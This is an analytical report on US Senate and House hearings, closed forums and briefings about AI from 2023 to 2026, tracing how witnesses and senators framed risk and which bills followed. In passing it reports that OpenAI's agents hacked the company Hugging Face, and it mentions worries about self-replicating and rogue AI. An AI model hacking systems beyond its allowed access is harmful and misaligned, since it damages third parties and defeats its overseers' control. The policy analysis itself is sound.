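Near the end, Marcus said "we've hardly talked at all about long-term risk". Altman thought it appropriate that they had mostly discussed current risks, but asked for time on future ones as well. In a memorandum that day, the law firm Akin Gump (2023) summarised the committee's worries as intellectual property, disinformation, consumer privacy, and economic and job security.

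### July 2023: extinction, elections and Taiwan

Two weeks after the May hearing, Altman, Amodei, Bengio and Russell were among several hundred people who signed a one-sentence public statement that placed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Amodei, Bengio and Russell were the witnesses in July, and Blumenthal's opening remarks were quite different from those in May. In the transcript, which also appears as the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2024), he described constituents transfixed by the image of a machine out of control and spoke of "human extinction". He still raised his earlier concern about jobs, saying, "The dangers are not just extinction but loss of jobs".

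Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, divided the risks into three periods. Bias, privacy violations and misinformation were already here. Misuse of AI for science and engineering would come next, and models that act on their own might eventually threaten humanity. He spent most of his time on the middle period. He said some steps in making a biological weapon require knowledge that people cannot find in textbooks or through Google. Anthropic had studied the problem with biosecurity experts for six months and found that existing models could supply some of this knowledge, though incompletely and unreliably. If the trend continued, he saw a substantial risk that AI would supply all of it within two or three years. He didn't describe the tests in his opening statement, so senators had to take much of this on trust.

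Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, said that he and other researchers now thought human-level AI might be only years or decades away. He asked for licenses, for spending on safety to match spending on capability, and for a network of secure laboratories in several countries to develop defenses against "rogue" AI. Russell, a computer scientist, had spent a decade studying how people can keep power over machines more capable than themselves. He proposed a kill switch for any system that breaks into other computers or replicates itself, and mandatory recalls of products that break the rules. He also wanted people to have a right to know whether they are dealing with a machine, which addresses fraud and disinformation as much as loss of control.

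Blumenthal's first question after these statements changed the subject to the 2024 election. He explained that nothing focuses the attention of Congress like an election. In response, Amodei discussed deepfakes and watermarks, and Russell described systems that could write disinformation aimed at one person and then "do that for a million people before lunch".

In his first round of questions, Hawley asked who owned the AI companies, beginning with Google's stake in Anthropic. He called AI in the hands of one, two or three corporations "the true nightmare." He later cited a newspaper report about Kenyan workers who were paid an average of between $1.46 and $3.74 an hour to screen violent and sexual text for ChatGPT.

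Hawley's questions turned Amodei's proposal to secure the AI supply chain into part of an argument about dependence on China, partly with Amodei's help. Amodei had advised the United States to secure everything from chipmaking equipment to the models stored on companies' servers. This would keep the technology away from dangerous users and give the country enough of a lead to impose strict safety rules on its own companies. Hawley asked whether the United States should restrict or ban components made in China. Amodei answered that he was thinking "in the other direction", about American products ending up in the wrong hands. Hawley then asked what a Chinese invasion of Taiwan would do to AI production, and concluded that the American and Chinese supply chains should separate quickly. Amodei agreed that chip production needed to move to the United States faster.

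Senators also left out some of the witnesses' caution when repeating their claims. In the second round, Blumenthal said that all three witnesses agreed that superhuman AI was "perhaps just a couple of years away", but they had not agreed on that. Amodei's estimate of two to three years was for biological misuse, and he expected fully autonomous models somewhat later. Bengio corrected Blumenthal, saying that it could take a few years but "could also be a couple of decades".

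Witnesses sometimes raised catastrophic and near-term risks in the same answer, as well as on the same panel. When asked at the end of the hearing what Congress should do first, Amodei recommended a testing and auditing system that would begin with problems like misinformation, then cover biological weapons, and later models that copy themselves. A senator concerned about any one of these dangers could support the tests.

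Accounts of the hearing emphasized different topics. *Hawley, Blumenthal Hold Hearing On Principles For Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2023), from Senator Josh Hawley's office, described a hearing on Big Tech's role in smaller AI companies, supply chains and jobs moving abroad. The first heading in Senator Richard Blumenthal's *Blumenthal Questions Anthropic CEO & Academic Leaders* was election security. *Partial transcript of recent Senate hearing*, posted on a forum for effective altruists, many of whom worry about AI catastrophe, reported that the hearing had focused on existential risk to a surprising degree.

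### Narrower subjects

The September 2023 hearing was about legislation and covered a broad range of topics. *Oversight of AI* (2023), a summary by the government-relations firm Tiber Creek Group, lists accountability, content authentication, children's safety, national security, the workforce, competition and intellectual property. Dally, the chief scientist of the chip company Nvidia, warned senators to weigh security rules against preserving the American lead. Hartzog, a law professor, instead urged them to go beyond half measures such as transparency rules and ethical principles, and to resist the idea that AI is inevitable.

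At the journalism hearing, Coffey, LeGeyt and Lynch, who spoke for publishers and broadcasters, complained that AI companies had used the industries' work without permission or payment. Jarvis, a journalism professor, defended the right to learn from published material. They were arguing about lost revenue, and the witnesses who described this harm ran established businesses.

The deepfakes hearing followed a focusing event in January 2024, when New Hampshire voters received phone calls that imitated President Biden's voice and told them not to vote in the state's primary. The senators invited Scanlan, who ran the state's elections and was the kind of outsider that such events should bring in. However, the other three witnesses ran companies that sold tools for detecting synthetic media, so most of the panel had a commercial interest in the remedy. One of them, Gupta, also raised competitiveness.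 He contrasted China's state-driven regulation with a market-driven American approach and warned senators against copying China.

### September 2024: the insiders

In a press release reposted by Public (2024), Blumenthal and Hawley announced their last hearing as an inquiry into "guardrails to protect consumers from the harms of AI". Much of the testimony went well beyond consumer protection. William Saunders, who had spent three years on OpenAI's technical staff, told the senators that companies like OpenAI were raising billions of dollars to build AGI, which OpenAI defined as autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work (*Written Testimony of William Saunders*, 2024). He warned that such systems could carry out cyberattacks by themselves or help create new biological weapons.

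He also said, "Security was not prioritized when I was at OpenAI", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Senate Subcommittee Hears Testimony on Risks of AI Management* (2024). He testified that for long periods he and hundreds of other engineers could have stolen the company's most advanced models. Unlike his forecasts, this was an eyewitness account that could be checked against OpenAI's records.

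Toner had served on OpenAI's board and left after its failed attempt to dismiss Altman in November 2023. She told senators that the public underestimated how seriously AI companies took the goal of building AGI. Mitchell, an AI ethics researcher whom Google had fired in 2021, spoke about how developers should test and document their systems. Harris, a former Meta employee who advised a California group on technology and democracy, spoke about lobbying. *Former OpenAI, Meta, Google officials urge Congress to adopt AI safety*, a news report on the hearing, quotes him as saying that companies call for regulation while their lobbyists work on "killing or hobbling" every AI bill. He added that without a federal law, developers would have to comply with 50 different state laws.

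The witnesses had different concerns, but they agreed that companies' promises were not enough. Princeton CITP's *How to Conduct AI Oversight*, by a researcher who attended, reports that they stressed it was not too late for Congress to change the industry's direction.

### How much of this was industry?

The only detailed study of the whole series reaches a harsh verdict. Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, analysed about 15 hours of testimony from the 21 witnesses. She sorted short passages, typically about three lines long, into themes, and asked which shared understandings of AI came up most often among industry representatives and were then adopted by senators. She identified three:

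- AI will bring tremendous benefits. Altman mentioned curing cancer and dealing with climate change as things that future systems might do, and in July Blumenthal listed both among AI's "enormously productive uses".
- AI is inevitable. Dally said that the genie was out of the bottle, and Senator Cory Booker of New Jersey used the same image.
- American AI companies advance national values and interests, a belief Leach calls AI nationalism. Gupta's warning about Chinese regulation is one of her examples, and Senator Chris Coons's hope for AI that strengthens open markets and democracy is another.

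She concludes that these speculative claims took the place of evidence, and that participants obscured or ignored existing harms, including energy use, environmental damage and discrimination.

Part of her argument rests on the witnesses, who, she writes, "overwhelmingly represent the technology industry". The text gives the figure as ten of sixteen participants, yet her appendix lists 21. The ten may come from an earlier draft. In the first five hearings, her appendix codes exactly ten people wholly or partly as tech industry, though out of 17 witnesses. For all six hearings, the share depends on the rule:

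| Who counts as industry | Witnesses | Share of 21 |
|---|---|---|
| Current staff of technology companies | 8 | 38% |
| Also those coded partly as industry (Marcus, Bengio, Mitchell) | 11 | 52% |
| Also those coded as formerly industry (Toner, Saunders) | 13 | 62% |
| Also Harris, for his earlier job at Meta | 14 | 67% |

Even the narrowest rule leaves Mitchell's classification uncertain. The witness list in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of AI* (2024) describes her only as a former Google scientist, but she was then chief ethics scientist at Hugging Face, an AI company, according to Whistleblower Network News' *Need for Whistleblower Protections in Artificial Intelligence Industry*. Counting her as current staff brings the total to nine.

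"Overwhelmingly" is defensible only under the widest counting rules, which treat Toner and Saunders as representatives of an industry they had come to criticise. They had insiders' technical knowledge but no reason to protect OpenAI, so a count of whose interests witnesses served should exclude them. Leach has a reason to include them if the count is meant to measure whose assumptions about technology witnesses shared, since Saunders took the prospect of AGI as seriously as Altman did.

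One could also use Ban and colleagues' category of business, which includes trade associations and companies of every kind. That adds Coffey, LeGeyt and Lynch to the eight, making 11 of the 21 witnesses, or 11 of the 20 from outside government, compared with a historical norm of nearly a third. Business did get more than its usual share, but three of the 11 had come to complain about AI companies. Whether the same holds for AI hearings in general has to be judged from the pooled counts.

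### Whether present harms disappeared

Leach's conclusion about present harms is too broad. Two of the six hearings, on journalism and election deepfakes, dealt almost entirely with such harms. Even in July, with three witnesses chosen largely for their views on catastrophe, senators asked about elections, telephone scams, musicians' pay and the wages of Kenyan contractors. In May, the discussion focused so heavily on near-term harm that Marcus had to ask for discussion of catastrophic harm.

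The evidence better supports her claims about the particular harms she names. All three July witnesses listed bias or discrimination among the risks, but senators hardly took it up. It got more attention in May, when Blumenthal mentioned housing discrimination, Alex Padilla of California asked about languages other than English, and Booker raised biased algorithms. Energy use came up chiefly when Marcus argued for international coordination, saying that companies should not have to train a separate model for every country because of the cost and the "huge climate impact".

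Perhaps organisation explains the difference. Publishers, broadcasters and songwriters have associations to speak for them, and senators have a personal interest in fake campaign videos. People wrongly denied a loan by an algorithm may not know it, and nobody on the six panels had come to testify for them. This fits Schattschneider's account of organised bias better than the idea that discussion of future risks displaced discussion of present ones.

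The transcripts support some of Leach's three understandings better than others. The strongest evidence for inevitability is how quickly everyone dismissed a pause in development. Blumenthal said that "the world won't wait", Booker said that nobody was pausing, and Marcus, who had signed the letter calling for a pause, agreed that it was unrealistic. Leach also writes that Blumenthal was unwilling to consider regulation that would slow AI development or limit the companies' power, but by July Blumenthal was proposing licences and outside testing. Hartzog and the September 2024 panel argued against inevitability.

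Some of Leach's quotations look different in context. Russell said that AGI could be worth $14 quadrillion, but he was explaining what drives companies to develop it, and he next cited Alan Turing's warning that machines would take control. Leach set out to find industry-dominated framings and reports examples rather than counts, so her study is good evidence that senators repeated industry's ideas but weaker evidence that those ideas displaced others.

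### From testimony to bills

In September 2023, a few days before their third hearing, Blumenthal and Hawley published a one-page plan called the *Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act*. Companies that build advanced general-purpose models, or that use AI in high-risk settings such as facial recognition, would need a licence from an independent oversight body, which could audit them. People harmed by AI could sue, and companies could not defend themselves with Section 230, the 1996 law that protects websites from liability for what their users post. The plan also called for export controls, a public database of AI incidents, notice to people who are interacting with an AI system, and safeguards for children.

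Licensing is the proposal most likely to have come from witnesses. Blumenthal's opening remarks in May already included testing, disclosure, access for researchers, limits on use and liability, but not licensing or a new agency. Altman proposed licensing a few minutes later, and Marcus asked for a Cabinet-level organisation. Blumenthal was doubtful that day, saying companies would "run circles around" any new agency that lacked scientific expertise. Ten weeks later he had "come to the conclusion" that the country needed one, and a licensing regime was first on his list of possible rules. The timing is consistent with his having learned from the witnesses, though they were not the only influence. Senator Peter Welch of Vermont reminded the May panel that he had introduced a bill for a digital commission the year before.

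The idea of liability came from the senators. In May, Hawley asked, "Why don't we just let people sue you?" Marcus thought lawsuits would be too slow, and Altman thought people could already sue. In July, Blumenthal said that he and Hawley had introduced their bill to deny AI companies Section 230 protection "based on that feedback" from panelists. The May witnesses had declined to claim this protection, but only after Dick Durbin and Graham pressed them about it. Blumenthal had been arguing for the abolition of Section 230 for about 15 years, so on this point the witnesses mainly endorsed a position the senators already held.

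The framework's smaller items came from several people. Montgomery and Russell had both asked that people be told when they are dealing with a machine. Amodei had raised supply chains, which are closely related to export controls. Blumenthal suggested the incident database in July, modelling it on aviation accident reports, and the witnesses signalled agreement. The framework left out Bengio's defensive laboratories, although Blumenthal had talked about countermeasures that same day.

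The framework never became a bill. Altman later dropped his support for its central idea, telling another Senate committee in 2025 that requiring government approval before release would be disastrous.

A bill more closely tied to the last hearing came in May 2025, when Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican who by then chaired the Judiciary Committee, introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act with Hawley, Coons and others. It would forbid companies to retaliate against workers who report violations of law, serious dangers to public safety or national security, or security failures that could let someone steal advanced AI. Workers could complain to the Labor Department and later go to court, and companies could not make them sign these rights away.

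Toner and Saunders had both asked for whistleblower protection, and the provision on theft closely matches what Saunders had described at OpenAI. But the idea predated the hearing. In June 2024, Saunders and other current and former employees of AI companies had published an open letter asking for a right to warn the public, and Grassley had written to OpenAI that summer about agreements that might silence its staff. The hearing added sworn testimony about a specific case, but it was probably not the source of the proposal.

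Hawley and Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in September 2025. It would create a Department of Energy testing program for models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Developers would have to take part before releasing such a model, or pay at least $1 million for each day of violation. The program would look for signs of loss of control and ways adversaries could weaponize a model, and would consider threats to civil liberties, competition and the labor market, which Hawley had raised from the start.

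The bill's core is government testing before release, which Altman, Marcus and Amodei had each recommended in 2023. Altman had also told Senator Jon Ossoff of Georgia that computing power was the easiest way to decide which models to regulate, although he would have preferred to use their capabilities. The bill's exact computing threshold had already appeared in President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI. The bill drops the independent licensing body. It also drops the right to sue, which Hawley pursued in separate bills. Its explicit concern with loss of control is new, and Hawley, its lead sponsor, had left that risk off his list of harms in May 2023. He had heard Bengio and Russell in July 2023 and Saunders a year later, but by 2025 he had also had two years to hear the same warnings elsewhere.

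## Closed forums and private briefings, 2023 and 2026

On September 13, 2023, the day after Blumenthal and Hawley's third hearing, about two-thirds of the Senate heard 22 guests discuss AI in private. Chuck Schumer of New York, then the Senate majority leader, hosted the meeting. He chaired no committee that dealt with AI. That June he had said that the "traditional approach of committee hearings" was not enough for AI and promised a series of "AI Insight Forums", according to Miller's *US Senate AI 'Insight Forum' Tracker* (2023). He organised them with two Republicans, Mike Rounds of South Dakota and Todd Young of Indiana, and a Democrat, Martin Heinrich of New Mexico. The four called themselves the Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group.

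### Nine forums and their guest lists

The forums were not hearings, so the rules on oaths, minority witnesses and records did not apply. The organisers kept reporters out, and at the first forum the senators in the audience could not ask questions. Seddiq's *Musk, Zuckerberg Lead Parade of Tech Titans to Senate AI Event* described the plan for the first forum as two three-hour sessions of guided questions, with Schumer moderating one and Rounds the other. Some later forums lasted only two hours.

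Schumer's office published his opening and closing remarks and most participants' written statements instead of a transcript. These documents include the views people chose to put on record but not the replies, so most evidence about the discussions comes from participants who spoke to reporters afterward.

The table combines Miller's lists with those in the working group's final report. It assigns framings by topic, which is a rough method. It counts the technology institute of the AFL-CIO, the main American union federation, as a union.

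| Forum (2023) | Participants | From unions | Closest framing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inaugural, September 13 | 22 | 3 | Mixed |
| Innovation, October 24 | 21 | 1 | Competitiveness |
| Workforce, November 1 | 15 | 5 | Near-term harm |
| High-impact uses, November 1 | 16 | 1 | Near-term harm |
| Elections and democracy, November 8 | 18 | 0 | Near-term harm |
| Privacy and liability, November 8 | 16 | 1 | Near-term harm |
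| Transparency and copyright, November 29 | 19 | 3 | Near-term harm |
| AI risks, December 6 | 17 | 1 | Catastrophic risk |
| National security, December 6 | 21 | 1 | Competitiveness |

Unions filled 16 of the 165 places at the closed forums, or nearly 10 per cent. That is more than double their historical share of congressional witnesses from outside government. Blumenthal's subcommittee called no union witnesses. Seven of the 21 Judiciary witnesses also attended a forum: Altman, Smith, Bengio, Russell, Mitchell, Coffey and LeGeyt.

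Attendance at the first forum is the hardest to count. The working group's list has 31 names, not 22, but each of the nine extra people came from the same organisation as another guest. Nick Clegg and Mark Zuckerberg, for example, were both from Meta. Seddiq reported that some executives would send deputies in the afternoon, which probably explains the difference.

Nine of the 22 guests that day were running technology companies at the time, fewer than the 13 technology chief executives usually reported: Altman, Zuckerberg, Elon Musk, Sundar Pichai of Google, Satya Nadella of Microsoft, Jensen Huang of Nvidia, Arvind Krishna of IBM, Alex Karp of Palantir and Clément Delangue of Hugging Face. Bill Gates and Eric Schmidt had formerly run Microsoft and Google, and Jack Clark had co-founded Anthropic, which makes 12. The count reaches 13 only if it includes Rumman Chowdhury, whose organisation,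 Humane Intelligence, tests AI systems and is not a technology company in the same sense. Even without her, technology companies had more than half the seats. The other nine guests were three union leaders, two heads of trade associations, two civil rights leaders, and the technology critics Deborah Raji and Tristan Harris.

Senators' attendance fell sharply after the first forum, which drew more than 65 of them. Besides the hosts, only two senators, Tammy Baldwin and Alex Padilla, attended any of the forum on AI risks, although Miller reports that more guests and staff than usual were there.

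### Thirty seconds for a probability of doom

Schumer's opening remarks at that forum, *Senator Schumer Opening Statement* (2023), set aside one hour for long-term risks and another for solutions. Bengio and Russell, who had testified to Blumenthal's subcommittee in July, attended, as did Malo Bourgon, head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that has long warned of extinction from AI. Anthropic sent its co-founder Jared Kaplan, and OpenAI sent Aleksander Mądry, its head of preparedness. Martin Casado represented the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, and Janet Haven represented Data & Society, a research institute that studies technology's effects on society. Of the 17 participants, seven came from companies or investment firms, five from universities, four from think tanks and nonprofits, and one from the labor movement.

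Schumer began by asking each of them to give, in thirty seconds or less, their "p(doom)" and "p(hope)" for AGI, the probabilities of a disastrous and a good outcome. Bourgon put his p(doom) in double digits but told Miller that he saw little use in an exact number, since anything in that range was unacceptable. Russell rejected the question, saying that doom was a decision problem because people could still choose what to build. Hodan Omaar of ITIF, a technology think tank, compared the danger to other unproven ones, such as physicists accidentally creating a black hole.

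Russell also told Miller that several participants had answered zero and that they were almost exactly the people with money at stake. Without a transcript, this claim rests on the memory of a participant who disagreed with them. The written statements do not record the answers to Schumer's question.

Okezue Bell, who led the youth technology group Fidutam, said the sharpest dispute was over whether AGI should be the main worry. Some participants argued that dealing with discrimination and disinformation now would help prevent larger disasters later. Others asked whether companies were exaggerating the danger to get rules that would keep out competitors, but participants told Miller that the group quickly dismissed this idea. Schumer said in *Senator Schumer Closing Statement* (2023) that all could agree that AI, if left unchecked, posed "both immediate and long-term risks", wording that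 both camps could accept because it did not say which risks should come first.

### National security the same afternoon

The ninth forum had a less varied guest list. Of its 21 participants, Miller counts two from civil society groups, the American Civil Liberties Union and the Brennan Center for Justice, and one from a union, the International Federation of Professional and Technical Engineers. The lists confirm all three. Of the other 18, nine worked for technology, defense or investment companies, one led the aerospace trade association, and most of the rest were former officials, retired officers or think tank staff. Miller lists one of them, Michèle Flournoy, as a managing partner of a consulting firm, while the senators list her as head of a think tank, so her category depends on the list used.

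In *Senator Schumer Opening Remarks*, Schumer (2023) made competition with the Chinese government the first topic. Miller counted eight references to China in about 450 words. Schumer then put the first few questions to Schmidt. Most of the technology representatives asked for more federal money. Matthew Biggs, the union's president, objected to requests for "big bets on AI" and wanted strict oversight of any spending. Patrick Toomey of the ACLU asked Congress for enforceable protections for civil liberties. *Senator Schumer Closing Remarks* (Schumer, 2023) listed American leadership and "robust investments to grow the defense AI industry" among the points of agreement.

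### What reached the roadmap

In May 2024, the four senators published a roadmap for Senate committees, based on the forums. They wanted Congress to provide at least $32 billion a year for non-defense AI innovation as soon as possible, and encouraged the Appropriations Committee to draft emergency legislation to close the gap between current spending and that level. The figure came from the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Schmidt chaired and which finished its work in 2021. By the senators' account, everyone at the innovation forum supported the commission's funding levels. This is close to what Kingdon described, since the proposal already existed when the occasion to advance it arose.

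On long-term risk, the senators encouraged companies to test their systems and not to release any that failed "industry standards", which would leave the industry to decide what counts as failure. They asked committees to consider rules based on what AI systems can do, and to work out when the law should require testing before release. They did not propose licences or a new regulator, which Blumenthal and Hawley had included in their framework eight months earlier. The risk chapter does not mention loss of control or extinction. AGI appears instead in the national security chapter, where the senators asked committees to define it, estimate how likely it is and how dangerous it would be, and then develop a policy.

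The senators treated present harms unevenly. They supported a comprehensive federal privacy law and legislation against AI-generated images of child sexual abuse, and suggested that committees consider banning social scoring, the rating of citizens by their behavior. They were more cautious about discrimination. Participants in the fourth forum had said that AI's effects on areas such as housing and health care were "not hypothetical, but are happening now", while the senators acknowledged in the roadmap that "some have concerns about the potential for disparate impact". The senators also recommended adding questions about data centers' energy use to a voluntary government survey.

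The senators were looking for areas of consensus, which helps explain the result. A chip company, a university and a union can all support a request for research money, and people who disagree about whether catastrophe is possible are more likely to agree to study it. The roadmap is therefore better evidence of what four senators from two parties could accept than of which testimony was most persuasive.

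### The argument over closed doors

Before the first forum, Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, said it would give technology companies a chance to lobby Congress "without anybody to push back against them". She later called the closed format a "terrible precedent". Delangue, who was on the guest list, wrote that the list might not be the most representative. After the event, the German Marshall Fund's *Taking Stock of the First AI Insight Forum* criticised the prepared speeches by chief executives and argued that lawmakers needed to be able to ask questions without fear of looking uninformed.

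Warren's criticism fits the first and last forums much better than the ones between them. Julia Stoyanovich, a New York University computer scientist who took part in the fourth, told Miller that the first had been unbalanced but that later ones included more diverse voices. But Dominique Harrison, a racial equity consultant at the same forum, said she had no chance to return to bias in lending during the two-hour session with 16 participants. Several people there said that the head of Clearview AI, a facial recognition company, got a notable amount of airtime.

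Several civil society groups, including the AI Now Institute, responded to the roadmap with a "shadow report" in 2024, arguing that the senators had prioritized industry and public subsidy over enforceable protections. This criticism is fair about funding, but it fits the privacy recommendation less well.

The organisers said they chose this format mainly because no single committee had jurisdiction over AI and because experts who rarely met could challenge each other more candidly in private. They meant the forums to supplement committee hearings, not replace them. Some evidence supports the claim about candor. Biggs and Russell each contradicted powerful people in the room, and Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, said she had expected a "nothingburger" and "learned a lot". But the organisers could have kept the discussions private and still released transcripts a few months later,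 so that outsiders could judge the candor for themselves.

### April 2026: a question about destruction

By the House Oversight roundtable of April 16, 2026, lawmakers needed less prompting to raise AI's dangers. Two Republican subcommittee chairmen had called it to discuss American dominance in AI, and one of them, Eric Burlison of Missouri, opened by praising the industry and asking how congressional districts could attract AI firms. Then Eli Crane, an Arizona Republican and former Navy SEAL, asked whether the panel believed that "we might be simultaneously engineering our own destruction". This account comes from *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026), a news report posted on Rep. Dave Min's website.

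Robert Atkinson, the founder of ITIF, replied, "I don't think it's going to kill us", but also said the government should seriously fund AI safety research. Mark Beall, of the advocacy group AI Policy Network, warned that the country could lose its competitive edge if Congress ignored national security. In May 2023, Blumenthal had read out a sentence about extinction and then asked about jobs. At this event, which was about dominance, a member brought up destruction, and at least one speaker responded by talking about competitiveness.

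The quotations in the report show a wider range of fears than the existential mood it describes. Crane's question is the only clear case of the catastrophic-risk framing. Min, a California Democrat, feared "a revolution on our hands" once his constituents felt AI's effects, which sounds more like unrest over lost jobs or income. Maxwell Frost, the ranking Democrat, predicted that Congress would fail to set guardrails and that in ten years "the house is on fire", but he didn't specify the cause. Many members also worried about Mythos, an Anthropic model that the company had restricted to selected customers because it could break into computer systems. Mythos was an existing product that posed a specific danger, and it may have done more than any speaker to put catastrophe on the agenda.

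### Sanders invites three speakers

The organisers of the roundtable chose not to hold a hearing, but Senator Bernie Sanders, a Vermont independent who sits with the Democrats, did not have the power to call one. He was the ranking member of the Senate's health and labor committee, and its Republican chair decided what hearings it held.

On September 9, 2026, Curi (2026) reported in *Sanders convenes senators for AI briefing amid mounting alarm* that Senator Bernie Sanders had invited all senators to a private, bipartisan briefing a week later. The planned speakers were Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI who now warns about its dangers; Max Tegmark, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk; and Ajeya Cotra, one of the independent researchers who had investigated how OpenAI's agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face. Sanders wrote that Congress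 "needs SERIOUS discussions about this issue", and his letter cited a viral post by Jacob Coxon, who had just quit Anthropic over its approach to safety.

Stan (2026) noted in *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers* that no one from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or Meta was due to speak. Sanders chose all three speakers, all of whom took the danger seriously, whereas at a hearing he would probably have chosen one witness. But he gave up the formal powers and record of a hearing, and senators would not hear the companies' side directly.

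Tegmark, who had taken part in Schumer's innovation forum three years earlier, told Fox after the briefing that concern about AI was finally breaking through in Washington and called for an "FDA for AI" (Cirrone, 2026, *MIT professor says AI risks are uniting Bernie Sanders, Steve Bannon*). The public accounts do not identify the senators who attended or describe their questions. Schattschneider's reasoning implies that Sanders, as the weaker side, should have wanted a bigger audience than a closed room. The briefing did have some value as publicity, because the letter reached a reporter a week in advance and a speaker gave an interview afterward.

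### What the bill owes to the briefing

On September 23, a week after the briefing, Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, presented the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. Sanders's earlier record suggests that the briefing had little influence on the bill. In February, he gave a Senate speech on AI as a technological revolution. In March, he proposed halting the construction of data centers. The first finding in his draft bill, Sen. Bernie Sanders's office's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), was that experts and industry leaders had warned of "catastrophic consequences". By early September, he was already sponsoring a pause in AI development.

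Sanders and Casar had announced their proposed ban on September 3, thirteen days before the briefing. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office, lists a permanent ban on superintelligence, a pause on advanced AI until a federal regulator sets safety rules, and a search for international agreements. The Senate was in recess until September 14 (Irwin, 2026, *Congress goes quiet as AI safety concerns mount*), so the briefing took place two days after senators returned.

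*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of the bill, defines superintelligence in two ways. The first covers systems that match or exceed human abilities "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. Matching people is a lower bar than the word "superintelligence" suggests and is close to what most companies mean by AGI. The second covers systems able to "plan and execute the disempowerment of humanity", which is a legal definition of loss of control. Violators could face up to 20 years in prison, a penalty that Global News' *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed in U.S. as rogue agent concerns ramp up* compares to those for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons.

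If the speakers changed the proposal at all, they probably changed only a detail. The most visible difference between the two announcements is that the "federal regulator" of September 3 had become a Cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence by September 23 (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*). Tegmark favored a strong regulator, but so did the sponsors before he spoke, and the change may have come from three weeks of drafting.

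The briefing therefore looks more like an effort to win support for a position than to form one. PBS News' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) describes the two sponsors as leading progressives and names no Republican beside them. The warnings of people like Hinton and Tegmark may well have influenced Sanders earlier, since he had written in *AI poses unprecedented threats. Congress must act now* of a "very real fear" that superintelligent AI could take control of the planet. But he probably invited the speakers because he had already heard those warnings.

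## The hearings on winning the AI race, 2025 and 2026

Republicans took control of the Senate in January 2025, and Ted Cruz of Texas became chair of its Commerce Committee. On May 8, he held a hearing called "Winning the AI Race: Strengthening U.S. Capabilities in Computing and Innovation". According to the committee's announcement, *Chairman Cruz Announces Full Committee Hearing on May 8th* (2025), its purpose was to find ways to "remove restraints on the AI supply chain and unleash American dominance". A witness who thought some restraints were necessary would therefore have disagreed with the hearing's stated purpose.

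None of the four witnesses was likely to do that. Sam Altman led OpenAI, and Lisa Su led AMD, which designs chips. Michael Intrator led CoreWeave, which rents computing power to AI developers, and Brad Smith was Microsoft's president. When Altman and Smith testified to Richard Blumenthal's Judiciary subcommittee in 2023, each appeared alongside a professor. Cruz's panel had no academics, officials, unions or advocacy groups.

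Cruz told the committee that "America has to beat China in the AI race" (Senate Commerce Committee, *Winning the AI Race*, 2025). He said the country had to choose between its tradition of entrepreneurial freedom and "the command and control policies of Europe". He attacked President Biden's executive order on AI and mocked proposals to test AI for discrimination. He also said that many companies had "foolishly" supported such ideas, and two of the companies represented at the hearing had asked for licensing two years earlier.

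The senior Democrat, Maria Cantwell of Washington, accepted that there was a race. "I am all for winning", she said. The Senate Commerce Committee's *At Hearing with Industry Leaders, Cantwell Seeks to Accelerate U.S. Leadership* presents her as pushing executives to spread American AI faster. But she wanted different policies, including federal research money, technical standards, and an alliance of democracies instead of tariffs.

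Altman set aside his prepared remarks and described learning to program as a boy in an attic in St. Louis. Su called AI a global race, and Intrator named China as the country's largest competitor. Smith said the industry was not trying to build machines that outperform people in every job. None of them described a harm that AI was already causing. Altman's written statement had a few sentences on safety, including a warning that AGI would "create new risk areas", but he left them out of his spoken remarks.

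### What 22 senators raised

Twenty-two of the committee's 28 members spoke. The table counts a senator under a framing if he or she mentioned it aloud at least once. Competitiveness includes any concern about American leadership, and near-term harm includes lost jobs and higher electricity bills.

| Framing | Democrats (12) | Republicans (10) | All (22) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competitiveness | 9 | 8 | 17 |
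| Near-term harm | 8 | 3 | 11 |
| Catastrophic risk | 1 | 1 | 2 |

Some of these classifications are debatable. For example, the count leaves out Missouri Republican Eric Schmitt's worry that AI would police "misinformation", because he was mainly criticising European regulation. Including it would not change the pattern.

Both references to catastrophe were brief and barely qualify as such. Tim Sheehy, a Montana Republican, joked that the executives' presence helped him sleep despite his worries about "Terminator and Skynet". John Fetterman, a Pennsylvania Democrat, asked about the singularity, the idea that AI will start improving itself faster than people can follow. Altman replied that the technology called for "humility and some caution", and Fetterman then praised the witnesses. Smith gave the most specific warning when Cruz asked what should replace a Biden-era rule on chip exports.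 Smith said that safeguards should stop people from using AI to create a pandemic, a biological weapon or a nuclear weapon.

Near-term harms got more attention. Amy Klobuchar of Minnesota linked more than 20 suicides in one year to the circulation of sexual images, some of them faked with AI. Jacky Rosen of Nevada raised antisemitism in AI models. Bernie Moreno, an Ohio Republican, told Altman that he surely didn't want his child's best friend to be an AI bot, and Altman agreed. Gary Peters of Michigan recalled Altman telling him a year earlier that AI could eliminate at least 70 per cent of jobs.

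However, these exchanges rarely went far. Edward Markey of Massachusetts asked Altman whether algorithms could cause discrimination and whether OpenAI guarded against it, and Altman answered "Of course" to both questions. Markey then described Black and Latino families losing mortgages and disabled people losing job opportunities, but nobody on the panel had studied or suffered these harms. The choice of witnesses probably limited what senators could learn about harms more than it kept harms off the agenda.

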